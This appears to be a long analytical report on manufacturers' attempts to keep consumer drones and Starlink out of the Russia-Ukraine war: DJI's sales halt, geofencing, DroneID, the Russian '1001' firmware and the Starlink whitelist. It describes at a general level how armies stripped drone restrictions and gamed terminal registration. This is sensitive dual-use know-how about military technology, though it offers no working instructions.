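Nikkei's *Moscow relying on 'dual use' equipment and third-party exporters* (2023) describes customs forms on which Russian companies marked imported drones, including DJI's, for use in the war. Nikkei could not tell whether the Chinese companies knew about these forms. The importers had stated their plans as clearly as DJI's rule could require, but to Russian customs officers and not necessarily to the seller.

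Mozur and colleagues reported that sales to Russia had slowed by March 2023, but the slowdown does not seem to have lasted. Chinese trading firms shipped at least $14.5 million worth of drone equipment to Russia in the first half of 2023, more than in the entire first year of the war, according to New York Times figures cited by Defense News. The two totals may not cover exactly the same goods, and both include brands other than DJI.

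### What the videos from the front show

Customs records do not show which drones soldiers fly. Faine Greenwood, a researcher in Boston, has tried to find out by collecting cases of drone use in the war, mostly from videos on social media. She records who posted each one and, where she can, the type of drone, who flew it and why. Her log also includes news reports and fundraising appeals, so not every case is a combat flight.

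By March 2023 Greenwood had examined more than 1,000 cases from about a year of war, according to NPR's *A Chinese drone for hobbyists plays a crucial role* (2023). She could identify the type of drone in half of them, and more than half of those drones were made by DJI. DJI was by far the most common make for both scouting and attacks.

DJI's share of all the cases could therefore be from just over a quarter, if none of the unidentified drones were DJI's, to more than three-quarters, if all of them were. Its true share may be lower than its share among identified drones, because a mass-produced model is probably easier to recognise than a drone a soldier built in a workshop.

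The videos are also a biased sample. Ukrainian units post their attacks daily, and NPR noted that the footage helps aid groups raise money for more drones. Useful but dull scouting flights are less likely to appear online. One drone can appear in a dozen videos while another crashes on its first flight and appears in none, so the number of cases can't be used to count drones.

Greenwood's count shows that the halt failed to remove DJI drones from the war. Quadcopters often lasted only a few flights, according to Mozur and colleagues, so few of those flying in early 2023 can have been left over from before the halt. But the count can't show whether the halt reduced the number of DJI drones at the front, because that would require a comparable count from before April 2022, when the war was only two months old.

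### How Ukraine kept buying

At first, Ukraine relied heavily on donors for drones. In early March 2022, weeks before the halt, Finnish volunteers delivered 140 DJI drones to the Ukrainian military for reconnaissance. A year later, advisers estimated that about half of Ukrainian troops' drones were foreign and most of those were DJI's, Mozur and colleagues reported. Russia's volunteer networks coordinated on Telegram, according to Bellingcat's *Identifying Small Drones from Screenshots and Displays* (2024).

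Much of this trade took place on the grey market, where people resell genuine products outside the maker's authorised channels. DJI had stopped selling in Ukraine but not in Poland or Germany, so a volunteer could buy a Mavic in either country like any other customer and drive it across the border. According to the same New York Times figures, most of Ukraine's Chinese drones and parts came through European intermediaries in the first half of 2023.

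In October 2023 Ukraine's prime minister, Denys Shmyhal, said the country was buying 60% of DJI's worldwide output of Mavic drones. DJI told Defense News that Shmyhal had no insight into its production and that his statement bore "no resemblance to reality". DJI did not give a figure, so the 60% is best treated as an unverified claim.

Prozorro, Ukraine's public procurement system, provides better figures. Ukrinform's *Defence Procurement Agency is largest customer of drones in Prozorro* (2024) reports that the defence ministry's purchasing agency had bought DJI Mavics worth 2.5 billion hryvnias through competitive tenders so far that year. A distributor selling to the agency would almost certainly have known that the buyer was military.

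In January and February 2026, the ministry ordered a record number of Mavics and similar drones, at least twice as many as in the same months of 2025, according to its announcement, *The Ministry of Defence contracted a record number of multirotor drones*.

Another set of contracts that year covered 41,000 drones from DJI and Autel, a smaller Chinese rival, for 6.91 billion hryvnias, according to *The Defense Procurement Agency contracted 41,000 Chinese drones*. The largest batch was 17,200 of DJI's Matrice 4T, a larger drone with a thermal camera, at roughly $4,000 each. The agency required drones made no earlier than 2024, so every DJI drone it received would have been made well after the company stopped doing business in Ukraine. It also required a 12-month warranty and service period. DJI refuses to service products in military use, so presumably the suppliers have to do the repairs themselves.

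Ukraine has been looking for a replacement. In January 2026 Fedorov, by then defence minister, promised a Ukrainian version of the Mavic with the same camera and a longer range. The record orders of the same two months suggest that Ukraine still depended on Chinese drones, although DroneXL (2026) took the promise as a sign that it had reached its goal of independence from them.

In September the Ukrainian company Vyriy unveiled a drone called Slavic, which it says can operate at up to 30 km, about twice the Mavic's range. Seven military units had tested it in combat, but Vyriy gave no price or production target, according to Laichter (2026), in *Ukraine unveils new Mavic alternative, but Chinese dependence persists*.

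Russia's reliance on Mavics is harder to measure because its purchases are less visible. Laichter described the drones as common on both sides of the front. More than four years after DJI stopped selling to Russia and Ukraine, both armies still depended on them.

### Price, delay and the balance between the armies

DJI's halt probably caused some delay and extra cost in its first months, because buyers who had used a local shop now had to find a foreign one or pay a middleman. There is little direct evidence of this. Sales to Russia slowed, which is consistent with a delay, but American export controls and sanctions were also in force by then, and nobody has separated their effects from those of DJI's halt.

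By 2026 there was little sign of a lasting premium. The agency paid between 174,950 and 179,999 hryvnias for each Matrice 4T kit, slightly less than the average of just over 182,000 in that year's contracts for the model, and most of its other prices had fallen too. Ukrainian manufacturers report delays and higher costs for Chinese parts (Kullab, 2026, *The not-so-secret vulnerability in Ukraine’s drone arsenal?*), but those come from the Chinese government's later export restrictions, not DJI's halt.

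Ukraine also had a substitute. StateWatch reported that it ordered 30,000 Autel Evo Max drones in February 2026 alone. The most expensive version cost an average of 210,667 hryvnias, almost a fifth more than DJI's Matrice 4T. The two drones differ, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much more Ukraine would pay if DJI drones became unavailable. But it suggests that even a fully effective refusal by DJI would have raised Ukraine's costs more than it reduced the number of drones.

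The halt applied to both armies but probably did not affect them equally. Russia could buy directly from Chinese exporters, while Ukraine bought mostly through European intermediaries, who would normally add a margin. But Ukraine also had foreign donors and easy access to shops across the European Union. Both armies got around the halt easily, so it is hard to say which lost more from it.

If the halt had worked, it would probably have hurt Ukraine more than Russia, at least in 2022, when Ukraine had a much smaller air force and had adopted small drones faster. Troiak's objection was therefore practical as well as moral.

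### "Once our products leave our control"

iFlight, a Chinese maker of FPV drones with no connection to DJI's similarly named subsidiary, has a policy that follows DJI's of April 2022 almost word for word. In May 2024, responding to reports that people had armed its drones, iFlight (2024) wrote that "once our products leave our control, we cannot influence their use". It said that it did not sell to countries at war, and that it had told its distributors to refuse customers in conflict zones and anyone who might modify the drones. Taken literally, that last instruction would exclude a good many hobbyists, since modifying FPV drones is part of the hobby.

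DJI made the same argument to the Wall Street Journal, saying it could not stop people from buying its drones elsewhere and taking them to Russia or Ukraine. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduced the passage.

This is true of a single drone that someone buys in a Warsaw shop and carries over the border, but much less convincing for an order of 17,200 drones. A maker can decide how many drones to supply to each distributor, ask where an unusually large order is going, and trace captured drones back to the dealer who sold them. DJI has said it will act on any information about dealers who break its rules, and Ukraine publishes its tenders online.

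But if DJI policed its distributors more strictly, it would probably take more drones from Ukraine than from Russia, unless it also dealt with Russia's indirect supply routes. Ukraine buys more openly, so DJI could find its suppliers by starting from a public database. Russia's drones come through dozens of small exporters and neighbouring countries.

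## Restrictions built into drones

A Mavic that reaches the front through the grey market still runs DJI's software, so a limit in that software can restrict drones that DJI's distributor contracts don't cover, as long as the owner doesn't tamper with it. DJI's drones have had two features that looked useful for this. Geofencing keeps a drone out of listed areas, and a radio signal called DroneID shows authorities where the drone and its pilot are. DJI developed both for civilian airspace, where most pilots want to follow the rules and the police can usually look for those who don't.

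### How geofencing works

A geofence works by comparing a drone's position with a map of restricted areas. DJI's drones store this map as a database, which owners update over the internet, and work out their position from satellite signals such as GPS. In *Drone Security and the Mysterious Case of DJI's DroneID*, Schiller, Chlosta and colleagues examined several DJI models and found that the flight controller, the onboard computer that keeps the drone stable, makes this comparison.

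Hunterbrook Media's *China’s DJI, World’s Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* describes the rules DJI applied to its drones in the United States until January 2025. In the strictest zones, a drone would not take off. If it approached such a zone from outside, it slowed down and hovered at the edge. If it got in anyway, it landed automatically, and the pilot could steer it sideways during the descent but couldn't make it climb. Many other zones only produced a warning, which the pilot could dismiss. Pilots could also ask DJI to unlock some areas. According to Vice's *Why Is Drone Manufacturer DJI Trying to Fight ISIS?*, employees reviewed each request by hand and could take several days to answer.

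After a DJI drone crashed in the White House grounds in January 2015, the company announced a no-fly zone reaching 15 miles around Washington. In *Programming No-Fly Zones into Drones*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2015) compared this to the software locks meant to stop people from copying music and films, and predicted that the no-fly zone would fail in all the same ways. The drone maker does have one advantage over music and film companies, because somebody has to modify each drone separately, while anyone who removes the lock from a song can send the song to the whole world.

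### DroneID and AeroScope

DJI drones broadcast a short radio message called DroneID about every 0.64 seconds. It contains the drone's serial number, position and home point, and the pilot's position. DJI sold a receiver called AeroScope to police forces and the operators of sensitive sites so that they could read these messages. An airport with an AeroScope can detect an unwelcome drone approaching and send someone to find the pilot.

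DroneID only helps someone else stop a flight, so its effect depends on who has the receiver and what they do to the pilot.

### Why neither feature detects a weapon

A geofence works from coordinates, and DroneID broadcasts coordinates and an identity, but neither uses information about what the drone is carrying. David Hambling, a writer on military drones, explains in CTC Sentinel (2025) that the typical grenade-dropping drone in Ukraine is an otherwise unmodified Mavic with a 3D-printed harness strapped to it. The drone's software has no record of the harness.

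A maker could perhaps program a drone to detect extra weight from how hard its motors were working. But anglers use similar kits to drop bait, and weight alone wouldn't distinguish bait from a grenade, so the restriction would interfere with fishing too. Even a good payload sensor would also miss drones that correct artillery fire, which may be the Mavic's most important use in the war, because they carry nothing extra.

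A drone maker that can't detect when its drones are armed can still block flights in areas where people are using armed drones. DJI seems to have tried this in 2017.

### Iraq and Syria, 2017

In late February 2017, while Islamic State was bombing its enemies from small drones, DJI added new no-fly zones over large parts of Iraq and Syria to its flight app. Kevin Finisterre, a drone security specialist, spotted the zones, and the news site The Register first reported them in April, according to Engadget's *DJI grounded its drones in Iraq and Syria to lock out extremists* (2017). The zones were timestamped 24 to 27 February, while US-backed Iraqi forces were advancing into western Mosul. DJI's spokesman, Adam Lisberg, would not tell Vice whether the company had acted on its own or at a government's request.

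Lisberg said that the system "was not designed to be undefeatable" and was only advisory. At least one company was already selling parts that disabled it. The zones also affected only one maker's products. The National's *Drone manufacturer updates software to prevent devices being flown in ISIL territory* reported that Dan Gettinger, a researcher at Bard College, had counted 32 types of drone in Iraq and Syria and six more he could not identify. It added that a geofence also blocks aid groups, journalists and friendly forces, who may be more likely than Islamic State to keep their software up to date.

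The best evidence on the zones' effect comes from *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018), a study from the US Military Academy at West Point. Islamic State's drone bombings peaked in spring 2017, after the zones had appeared, and Rassler thinks the group kept up that pace until at least June. His evidence for June is thin. A soldier near Raqqa told French journalists that drones bombed his side 15 or 16 times a day. That would make about 450 attacks a month in one area, several times the estimate of 60 to 100 or more a month for both countries together. The soldier may have been describing an unusually bad week, or the estimate may be far too low, but neither figure is evidence that the zones stopped the group from flying its drones.

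By late September, US-backed fighters had reported only seven Islamic State drones that month. Other causes explain the decline since February better than the geofence does. US officials credited airstrikes in eastern Syria, according to *Islamic State's Drone Operation Faltering, But U.S. Commanders See Broader Danger Ahead* (Hennigan, 2017). Strikes on 12–14 September killed three senior members of the group, whom the US military described as drone experts in *Strikes Kill ISIS Drone Experts* (CENTCOM, 2017). Those deaths came so late that they can explain only the end of the decline. Islamic State was also losing its territory, and Hambling credits American jamming with countering most of its drones.

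Rassler reports that the anti-Islamic State coalition tried to cover all of Mosul with a no-fly zone for commercial drones, and that the Islamic State reportedly got around it with simple changes to its drones. He is not sure those changes worked. DJI drones kept arriving in the region. Syrian forces later seized one near Idlib, a model DJI had released only in April 2017, according to the Meir Amit Intelligence and Terrorism Information Center's *ISIS's use of drones in Syria and Iraq*.

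The zones may well have grounded some drones, especially those of fighters who accepted an update without thinking about it, but nobody seems to have counted how many. If the zones had been a major obstacle, the attacks should have fallen in March or April, but they peaked around then.

### Why DJI doubted a no-fly zone over Ukraine

In a March 2022 letter, Mykhailo Fedorov asked DJI to block only drones bought or activated outside Ukraine. DJI answered that a no-fly zone, if Ukraine formally requested one, would apply to every DJI drone in the country, according to Tom's Guide's *Ukraine asks DJI to make country 'no-fly' zone for Russian-operated drones*. That would have grounded Ukraine's own scouting drones too. Even Fedorov's narrower request had a problem, because it could have blocked the donated drones from abroad that Ukraine was also relying on.

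DJI also warned that the zone might not work. Its European communications director, Barbara Stelzner, told Bateman that users do not have to connect to the internet to update the geofencing data, so a new zone would not take effect on a drone that stayed offline. This matters less for airports, which stay in the same place and are already on the drone's stored map when it leaves the factory.

A zone like this would therefore ground only the drones whose owners update them. An army can order its pilots to stay offline, but volunteers, reporters and rescue workers probably won't all hear about the order, so the zone could end up grounding mostly civilian drones.

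But Stelzner's explanation applies only to drones that have already left the factory. DJI could have put the new zone into every drone it made from then on. Drones at the front did not last long, so within months most of those still flying would have had the new map. Each army would then have had to modify large numbers of drones to keep flying them, and both soon had a much stronger reason to do so.

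### A signal that gave pilots away

A pilot whose position shows up on an AeroScope may get a visit from the police in peacetime, but in Ukraine could come under artillery fire. C4ISRNET reported that Ukraine's government believed Russian forces were using AeroScopes to find and kill drone pilots. A spokesman for a Ukrainian air-intelligence unit said the Russians could locate its pilots and begin targeting them within five or six minutes. Volodymyr Demchenko, who flew DJI drones for an eight-person team, described the same danger to CNN, according to DroneDJ's *Could Russian use of AeroScope drive Ukraine pilots from DJI drones?* (2022). It is unclear how many pilots died this way. One military instructor said losses were high at first because pilots took too few precautions.

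Ukraine had AeroScopes too, but some malfunctioned, and people accused DJI of disabling them. DroneXL reported that Lisberg called this false and said long power or internet outages might have caused the faults. No public evidence contradicts him. But if only one army's receivers work, the tracking system favours that army, whatever its maker intended.

When Fedorov asked DJI to switch the tracking off, the company wrongly replied that it "cannot be turned off". Researchers had quietly shown in 2018 that it could be, and in May 2022 programmers released free software that hid a drone from AeroScope. DJI had also said that the signal was encrypted, which would have prevented anyone without an approved receiver from reading it. According to DroneXL (2022), Finisterre showed on 31 March 2022 that it was not encrypted. Schiller and colleagues confirmed this by building a receiver from ordinary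 parts that read the signal without a secret key, though its range of about 10 metres made it useless on a battlefield.

DJI then seems to have stopped users from turning off the signal. A Ukrainian officer and a drone researcher told C4ISRNET that from about June 2022, new DJI drones arrived with software that no longer allowed it. DJI did not immediately respond to C4ISRNET's questions. The change was consistent with DJI's opposition to any combat use of its drones, since it made them more dangerous to fly in combat. Pilots kept using the drones but looked for deeper modifications, and Hambling wrote in 2025 that people were altering Mavics "on an industrial scale" to stop them from broadcasting.

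This also weakened geofencing, because DJI had put the no-fly zones behind the same lock as the signal. Few soldiers would go to much trouble to remove a harmless restriction on flying over airports, but both armies had a strong reason to silence a signal that could get them shelled. Once a technician was modifying a drone to do that, removing the no-fly zones as well took almost no extra work.

### The "1001" firmware

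The best-known result is "1001", an altered version of DJI's own firmware made by a volunteer group called Russian Hackers for the Front. The group opened a Telegram channel in July 2023 and released the first version, for the DJI Mavic 3, a few weeks later. Oleg Shakirov, a Russian cybersecurity researcher, writes in a post for Tufts University's Fletcher School (*Hackers Disrupt Russia’s Drone Weaponization Network*) that the firmware disables DroneID, removes the no-fly zones and the limits on height and distance, and lets the drone fly without satellite navigation, so that false GPS signals don't affect it. The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones* reports that it also allows larger batteries.

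The group does not offer the firmware for public download. Soldiers take their drones to a service centre, where staff install it from a terminal, a special laptop that connects to the group's servers. Shakirov thinks the developers chose this system to keep their work away from civilians and Ukrainians. After defeating DJI's control over its software, the group tried to restrict who could use its own firmware. Like DJI, it has not entirely succeeded, since there are occasional reports of leaks.

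All the figures for the size of the operation come from the group and its network. No outsider has verified them.

| Date of claim | Drones modified, in total |
|---|---|
| Early August 2024 | More than 90,000, at over 400 installation points |
| 16 August 2024 | 100,000 |
| 2 March 2025 | About 200,000 |
| End of May 2025 | 250,000 |

Samuel Bendett, an American analyst of the Russian military, doubted the 90,000 figure when the group published it, DroneXL reported. Shakirov finds the numbers believable. The total grew by about 500 drones a day between August 2024 and March 2025, or one or two a day for each service centre, which is not much work for a technician.

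The supply of drones is harder to explain than the labour. The group averaged 7,500 drones a month in its first year. At $2,000 each, they would cost $15 million a month, about as much as all the drone equipment Chinese trading firms were known to have shipped to Russia in the first half of 2023. Either imports grew enormously, mostly along routes the trade data missed, or the group exaggerated. It may also have counted some drones more than once, since it has released dozens of versions and a drone could come back for a newer one. The true figure could be well below 200,000 and still be far too large for DJI to dismiss as the work of a few hobbyists.

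Russian military bloggers have since claimed that more than 400,000 Mavics have been modified. Robotics Press' *400,000 Modified DJI Mavics in Ukraine Redefine the Western Procurement Risk Calculus*, a weak source, reports the claim but treats the number as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

### The attack on the servers

In July 2025, unknown hackers broke into the group's servers, put false messages on the terminals, and shut the servers down. The developers told service centres to disconnect their terminals as a precaution. They said the attackers had not altered the firmware, and Shakirov reports that the developers checked the installations from the week before the attack.

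Nobody claimed responsibility. Shakirov thinks Ukraine's military intelligence agency, the GUR, is a reasonable guess. In February 2024 the GUR and a Ukrainian hacker group had both taken credit for disrupting a similar Russian firmware project.

Shakirov estimates that the stoppage could have held up 500 to 560 drones a day. On the group's own figures, a ten-day pause would have delayed 5,000 to 5,600 drones. But the pause did not affect drones that already had the firmware, and technicians could install other modified software in the meantime. It is unclear how long the disruption lasted or whether soldiers at the front noticed it.

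The attack still interrupted the modification of DJI drones across much of Russia at once, which DJI's restrictions had not done. It worked because the volunteers had made every installation of the modified firmware depend on a central server. DJI could not legally copy the method, and drones that already have the firmware no longer need a server.

### The end of hard geofencing in the United States

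On 13 January 2025 DJI stopped blocking flights over restricted areas in the United States. Its apps now show official data from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US air safety regulator, and the former no-fly zones have become "enhanced warning zones". A pilot who approaches an airport or a prison gets an alert but can keep flying. DJI had begun the same change in Europe a year earlier.

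DJI (2025) said that this returned control to operators, in line with the principle that the operator bears final responsibility. In a second post, DJI said that geofencing had always been "an educational - not an enforcement - tool". The company had called it advisory since at least 2017, so it did not invent this explanation to justify the change. Still, "educational" is an odd description of a system that could stop a drone from taking off.

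DJI had some good practical reasons. A pilot could get official permission within moments to fly near an airport, but then have to wait for a DJI employee to unlock the drone. The company said these delays were especially hard on public safety agencies doing lifesaving work. No regulator required geofencing, and the FAA confirmed that it did not. American rules do require drones to broadcast an identity through a system called Remote ID, which DJI compared to a licence plate.

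Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, disagreed with the change. He said there was "substantial evidence" that automatic geofencing had contributed to aviation safety, according to Popular Science's *New DJI drone policy could fuel even more conspiracy theories*. He is probably right about careless pilots, who are the people a default setting can help. Four days before the change, a DJI Mini had damaged a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles. Automatic geofencing was still in place then, though critics cited the collision as a warning about removing it. The authorities had closed that airspace only temporarily, and a drone needs an internet connection before the flight to receive an update about a new closure. Stelzner had described the same weakness in Ukraine.

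Holding operators responsible makes sense where a court can punish them. It does not restrain an army, whose pilots are following orders, and it does little to deter someone planning a serious crime. But DJI gave up little control over military use in practice, because the armies that depended on its drones were already removing the restrictions.

### What a stronger lock would need

A stronger lock would have to prevent owners from replacing the software and let the maker change the rules after the sale. This would require signed firmware, secure hardware and regular online checks.

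**Signed firmware.** The maker attaches a cryptographic signature to its software, and the drone runs only software that has one. DJI already does this, but Schiller and colleagues found flaws that let them bypass the signature check on some models. They reported 16 vulnerabilities in all, and DJI fixed them. New flaws continue to appear, and in August 2026 Spain's cybersecurity institute published a notice of a critical one in several DJI models (INCIBE's *CVE-2026-78251* (2026)), though it concerns flight records and updates rather than no-fly zones. Signing also takes away some of civilians' control over machines they own. Farmers and researchers could not adapt the software to unusual jobs, and if the maker went out of business or dropped a model, nobody else could fix its software.

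**Secure hardware.** Someone with physical access to the drone can attack the part that checks the signature. To resist this, the maker would need to add a tamper-resistant chip that stores the keys and checks signatures, and tie the drone's other important parts to that chip. This would raise the price and make independent repair harder, because a replacement circuit board taken from a broken drone might no longer work. It also would not secure the drones DJI has already sold.

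**Regular online checks** would prevent a drone from flying unless it had recently contacted the maker's server, which could send it a new map or keep it grounded. This would deal with the problem Stelzner described, but only if the checks were frequent. If a map expired after 30 days and a drone at the front survived for a week, most drones would crash before their first check. Daily checks might work, but surveyors in deserts and rescue teams in places where an earthquake has knocked out the phone network would then also need a connection every day.

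Daily checks would also tell the maker much about where its customers fly. Many American officials would strongly object to that, because the largest maker is Chinese. A server failure could ground civilian drones everywhere, and the servers would be the same kind of target for hackers as the 1001 developers were. Governments might also make their own demands of the maker. DJI's map already blocked flights near Tiananmen Square, and Vice worried in 2017 that the company could be pressured to block them over protests or factory farms.

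China now requires some built-in restrictions on drone flight. Since January 2024, newly activated drones in mainland China have needed real-name registration before they can take off normally, according to DJI's *China Compliance Sample* (2024). Under national standards that took effect on 1 May 2026, a drone must also be unable to fly before activation or after deactivation, Science and Technology Daily (2025) reported. Owners must state their identity and the intended use, and the drone must not take off if its identification system fails, according to Sixth Tone. Older drones can meet some of the requirements with add-on modules until May 2029, when full compliance becomes compulsory, according to ICAO's *Civil Unmanned Aircraft System Operational Identification Progress in China*.

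DJI could presumably apply something similar to the drones it sells abroad. An activation check alone would not keep them out of a war, because a volunteer can activate a Mavic in Warsaw, give "photography" as the intended use, and then drive it to Ukraine. DJI would have to keep checking after activation. SpaceX can cut off a Starlink terminal remotely because the terminal needs the satellite service to work, but a Mavic can fly without any connection to DJI unless DJI designs it to require one.

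DJI would also have to decide whose drones to switch off. A geofence applies to every drone in an area, so blocking only one army would require a whitelist of exempt devices. Both armies also have first-person-view (FPV) drones, which DJI's locks don't affect. Volunteers can build an FPV for under $500 from parts ordered online and run it on open-source flight software that has no such locks. An FPV is much worse than a Mavic for scouting but better at destroying tanks, and Ukraine planned to buy 4.5 million FPVs in 2025.

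## Cutting off a live service: Starlink on Russian drones

A Starlink terminal is a small dish that connects to the internet through satellites in low orbit. Unlike a Mavic, it needs its provider's network to work. The provider, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company SpaceX, can refuse service even to a terminal that has changed hands several times.

To refuse service to the right terminals, SpaceX has to tell them apart. Each terminal identifies itself to the network and belongs to a customer's account. The network has to know roughly where each terminal is to serve it. A volunteer in Ukraine who used to build internet infrastructure in the United States said in Euromaidan Press' *Can Starlink block Russian drones?* that SpaceX knows "exactly where those Starlink terminals are located". SpaceX can calculate a terminal's speed from its changing position, and so detect one that is moving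 as fast as a drone. But SpaceX can't tell from this information which army has a terminal, or whether a fast-moving one is on an attack drone or a rescue helicopter.

### Terms of use and early limits

*Elon Musk says Ukraine broke Starlink rules with drone strikes* (Silverman, 2026) quotes Starlink's terms, which call it a commercial product that "is not designed or intended for use with or in offensive or defensive weaponry". This passage describes SpaceX's intentions but doesn't plainly forbid anything. Musk still calls offensive drone strikes an explicit violation. He also says the commercial service is open to "civilian or defensive use", even though the passage mentions defensive weapons too.

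SpaceX began limiting Ukraine's use of Starlink long before it acted against Russia's. *No connection*, an article in the independent Russian news outlet The Insider, says that Musk personally ordered a shutdown during Ukraine's Kherson counteroffensive in autumn 2022. Reuters' sources said he feared that too much Ukrainian success would provoke a Russian nuclear response. For the same reason, he denied service to Ukrainian naval drones near Crimea that were reportedly meant to attack Russia's Black Sea Fleet.

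*Tethered to Starlink* (Kuragina, 2026) reports that SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said in February 2023 that the company was restricting the use of Starlink for controlling attack drones. SpaceX offers armed forces a separate service, Starshield, which uses the same technology but is sold under government contracts, mainly to the Pentagon. By December 2024 the Pentagon had contracted for about 3,000 terminals in Ukraine to use Starshield, around 2% of the roughly 160,000 terminals in the country.

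The other 98% included tens of thousands that Ukrainian forces used for communication, partly to help aim weapons. An artilleryman said a live drone feed over Starlink let his unit start firing on a target within three to five minutes. SpaceX's restriction on attack drones therefore never stopped Starlink from being used to aim weapons.

### Smuggled terminals on strike drones

SpaceX has never officially sold Starlink in Russia. According to Kolomychenko's *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?* (2026), reports emerged in 2024 that Russian troops in occupied Ukraine were using terminals that middlemen had imported through third countries and registered to front men. TechSpot reported that thousands had been smuggled through the Central Asian black market. Soldiers used them for internet access and to relay video from drones. Some mounted terminals on horses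 to make mobile access points, according to The Insider.

Russian units then began putting terminals on the drones themselves. *Russia's Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026), from the Institute for the Study of War, a US think tank that tracks the war daily, gives the best chronology. In November 2025 an elite drone unit called Rubikon started flying Starlink-equipped Molniyas, cheap drones made partly of plywood and foam. A Molniya normally has a range of about 30 km, but with satellite control Russian forces could attack vehicles up to 100 km behind the front, including on the main highway supplying Ukrainian troops in the east.

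In mid-January 2026, Russian forces added Starlink terminals to the faster BM-35 drone, and on 26 January these drones reached Kyiv. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said the drones flew low, resisted jamming, and let an operator steer them in real time over long distances.

On 27 January Russian drones hit a passenger train in the Kharkiv region, killing at least five people. The Insider calls this attack the formal pretext for Ukraine's campaign against Russian use of Starlink. But Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist in drones and electronic warfare who advised Fedorov, thought the drones had more likely used a mesh network, in which each drone relays the signal to the next until it reaches the operator. He also attributed a 1 February attack on a bus carrying miners, which killed at least 12, to drones using a mesh network. The cut-off therefore could not have prevented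 the bus attack and might not have prevented the train attack.

### The speed limit and the whitelist

Accounts of the cut-off differ by a few days, mainly because SpaceX and Ukraine took two separate measures. By 31 January, at Ukraine's request, SpaceX was blocking terminals that moved faster than 90 km/h. Musk wrote on 1 February that the steps against unauthorised Russian use seemed to "have worked", and the Institute for the Study of War dates the whole block to that day. But Ukraine's cabinet adopted the whitelist later. Fedorov announced the decision on 2 February, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine launches verification of Starlink terminals* (2026). On 5 February he reported that the first registered terminals were working and that Russian ones were not. So the Russians probably lost Starlink on their fastest drones first, and at their command posts a few days later.

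The speed limit could not have been enough on its own, because it would not stop slower drones or stationary terminals in trenches. A Russian military blogger put the BM-35's speed at 150 to 200 km/h, well above the limit, but gave only 40 to 60 km/h for other Russian reconnaissance drones.

The whitelist covered these cases, but only because Ukraine could find out which terminals were its own and tell SpaceX, which could then disconnect the others. Only about half of the roughly 200,000 terminals in Ukraine had come through official channels. Many of the rest belonged to Ukrainian soldiers and civilians, and SpaceX alone might not have been able to tell a dish that a volunteer had bought in Poland from one that a smuggler had bought in Kazakhstan.

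Soldiers registered through DELTA, Ukraine's battlefield management system. Civilians and companies could use a state website or a public service centre, where registration was free and required a single visit, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Begins Tracking Starlink Terminals to Disable Those Used by Russian Forces*. Officials updated the list once a day, so applicants might have to wait, Fedorov said in Ukrinform's *Verified Starlink terminals operational as Russian access blocked*. Some Ukrainian units that sent in their details late also lost service, Beskrestnov acknowledged in Euromaidan Press' *Russia used Starlink in strike drones that reached Kyiv*.

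This was a small burden for most civilians, but a heavier one for people near the front who depended on Starlink because other networks had failed. The process also gave the state a register of who had a satellite terminal. That may be justified in a country at war, but the register could be dangerous under a government that wanted to find journalists or opponents.

Nearly two years passed between the first reports that Russia was using Starlink terminals and the whitelist. Kolomychenko thinks the terminals' appearance on drones pushed Ukraine and SpaceX to act. Once they did, the main steps took about a week, which suggests the technology was not the main obstacle.

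### What changed at the front

The strongest evidence that the cutoff had an effect concerns strikes far behind Ukrainian lines. The Insider reported that Rubikon stopped publishing videos of such strikes after early February. According to the Institute for the Study of War, the unit kept posting about its attacks but no longer said exactly where they had happened. Rubikon chooses what it publishes, so this alone would prove little, but Ukrainian soldiers also noticed that the Molniyas had stopped attacking supply routes in the Dnipropetrovsk region. That is consistent with the loss of Starlink, since a Molniya would struggle to reach most of those targets without a satellite link.

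Russian ground communications also suffered. A Ukrainian signals specialist told The Insider that Russian troops on his part of the front had gone back to radios and wired field telephones. A source in another Ukrainian unit saw far fewer Russian reconnaissance flights. The Russian war correspondent Alexander Sladkov wrote that control over parts of the front had "rolled back to 2022".

It is less clear how much this mattered. Beskrestnov claimed that "all command and control has collapsed", while Russia's deputy defence minister, Alexei Krivoruchko, said that the loss had not affected drone operations at all. Neither claim is very believable. Russia's pro-war bloggers ridiculed the official denials, and an army without any command could not have kept up well over a hundred attacks a day. Kolomychenko's prediction of "inconvenience and inefficiency, but not the collapse of command systems"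 seems closest to the truth.

Ukrainian officials reported fewer Russian assaults. The General Staff recorded 338 combat engagements on 1 February, but never more than 200 a day between 2 and 8 February. The average for the period was about 180 a day, so 1 February was unusually violent and most of the drop was probably a return to normal. In bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026), a source in the General Staff more cautiously reported fewer attacks only in some areas.

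Ukraine also began its most successful offensive since summer 2023. By one estimate, its forces retook more than 200 square kilometres in less than a week, though a more conservative estimate was 49. NATO officials attributed the success directly to the Starlink shutdown, but Ukraine had also moved large forces to that part of the front.

On 10 February, the Russian authorities also disrupted their own army's communications by slowing down Telegram, a messaging app that many units used to share coordinates and drone footage. The slowdown came too late to explain the army's trouble in the first week of February, but it makes it hard to say how much of the later disruption was due to the Starlink cutoff.

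Russian forces also changed weapons. On 17 February a Ukrainian military spokesman, Vladyslav Voloshyn, said Russian troops in the Zaporizhzhia area were making fewer attacks with first-person-view drones but dropping more glide bombs. A glide bomb is worse than a drone at hitting a moving truck but does much more damage to a building. So drone attacks fell more than attacks overall.

### False registrations

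Since the whitelist depended on who registered a terminal, the Russians looked for Ukrainians to register theirs. Some offered money, and Ukraine's agency for prisoners of war said others were blackmailing the families of captured soldiers. One Russian channel claimed to know of 200 successful registrations by paid Ukrainians. Ruslan Leviev, who founded the investigative group Conflict Intelligence Team, told Kolomychenko that soldiers might also be able to change a terminal's serial number.

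A Ukrainian hacker group, the 256 Cyber Assault Division, took advantage of the demand by setting up fake registration services on Telegram. It said it had collected the locations of nearly 2,500 Russian terminals and almost $6,000 in fees, and had identified 31 Ukrainians willing to help the Russians. Ukraine's defence ministry confirmed the operation but not necessarily every figure.

If both sides' numbers are roughly right, for every successful false registration the Russian channel knew about, the hackers had located about 12 Russian terminals whose users were still trying to get back online. SpaceX can see a terminal's position, so it could still detect a false registration later if, for example, a dish registered to a family in Lviv connects from a Russian trench.

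### The six-month forecast and Rassvet

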